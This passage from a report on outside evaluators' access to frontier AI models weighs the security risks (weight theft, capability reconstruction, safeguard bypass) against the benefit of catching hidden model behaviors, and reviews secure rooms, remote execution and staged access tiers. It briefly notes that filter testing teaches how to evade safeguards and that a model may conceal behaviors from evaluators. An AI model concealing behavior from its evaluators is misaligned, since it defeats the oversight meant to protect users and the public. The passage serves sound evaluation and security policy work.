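Developers can accept that evaluators need deep access to support serious claims and still think granting it is too risky. A model's weights may represent an enormous investment, and anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards.

Hurel and colleagues based their account of the security risks on three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with experts, which involved 39 people in all. Google supported the project, and participants came from AI companies, evaluation groups and governments, among others. The report sorts the risks into seven categories: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. Its Access–Risk Matrix gives an indicative severity for each combination of risk category and access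 type.

The matrix is more useful than a single label such as "white-box" because the types of access it distinguishes need different safeguards. Someone who can read weights might steal them, while someone who can change weights or safety controls might damage the model. The matrix also separates access to training data, system settings and computing infrastructure. A developer could decide that an evaluator needs to read activations but not to see the network connecting the developer's servers.

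Even gray-box access can reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the size of its internal layers. An evaluator who can test the safety filters also learns how to get past them, and a malicious one could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies, such as METR, which now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

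Nobody has measured the numbers needed to tell whether these risks outweigh the benefit, but the running example illustrates the trade-off. Moving from gray-box testing with undistorted reasoning text (d = 0.61) to white-box testing (d = 0.9) would catch a hidden behavior in another 1.45% of systems, given a 5% prior. If each catch avoids a loss of 1,000 units, deeper access avoids an average loss of 14.5 units per system. If it also brings a 0.1% chance of a leak, the leak would have to cause a loss of more than 14,500 units to outweigh the benefit, or more than 1,450 units if the chance is 1%.

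The developer suffers much of the harm from a leak, while users and the public may suffer much of the harm from a hidden behavior. A developer can therefore reasonably conclude that deeper access is bad for it, even when that access is good overall. Deeper access could also be good for the developer but bad overall, since a stolen model with dangerous abilities could harm many people who had no say in how the company protected it.

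### Secure rooms, remote execution and staged access

Most replies to the security objection are proposals for making a leak less likely without reducing evaluators' ability to detect problems. Hurel and colleagues recommend established security principles, such as giving each person only the access a task requires and ending that access on a fixed date. They assign responsibility for each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

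A secure room suits documents and conversations. The evaluator reads sensitive material at the company, on the company's equipment, and leaves without copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also propose having AI systems summarize material that is too sensitive to share, although the evaluator would then have to trust the summary. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

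Remote execution, the de facto white-box access described earlier, is better suited to weights and activations because only results leave the company's servers. Stealing a model with a trillion one-byte weights would require moving a terabyte of data, while probe scores for 3,000 trials, at eight bytes each, take up only 24 kilobytes. If the company limited outgoing data to one megabyte a day, the evaluator could work normally, but copying the weights would take a million days. Such a limit can't protect secrets that can be stated in a sentence, such as a new training method.

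Trusted execution environments could add protection for both sides, but Charnock and colleagues say such tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. The 2025 hardware attacks matter less for theft here than for attestation. A developer that runs the test on its own servers already has the weights, so a broken enclave would mainly expose the evaluator's questions.

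These arrangements take staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and using standard terms instead of negotiating each contract. Transluce, for example, will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a published standard for outside evaluations.

Companies can also widen access in stages, which lets them learn whether an evaluator protects their secrets before sharing more of them. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, those in the second see more and can publish without approval, and those in the third work much as employees do.

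Charnock and colleagues would instead set the level of access according to the model, with the deepest access for large jumps in capability or for releases that depend on the evaluation. The two approaches can conflict. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, one of the most serious subjects in the report. Reuters places SecureBio in the first tier, where evaluators get the narrowest access and can't publish without permission. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.
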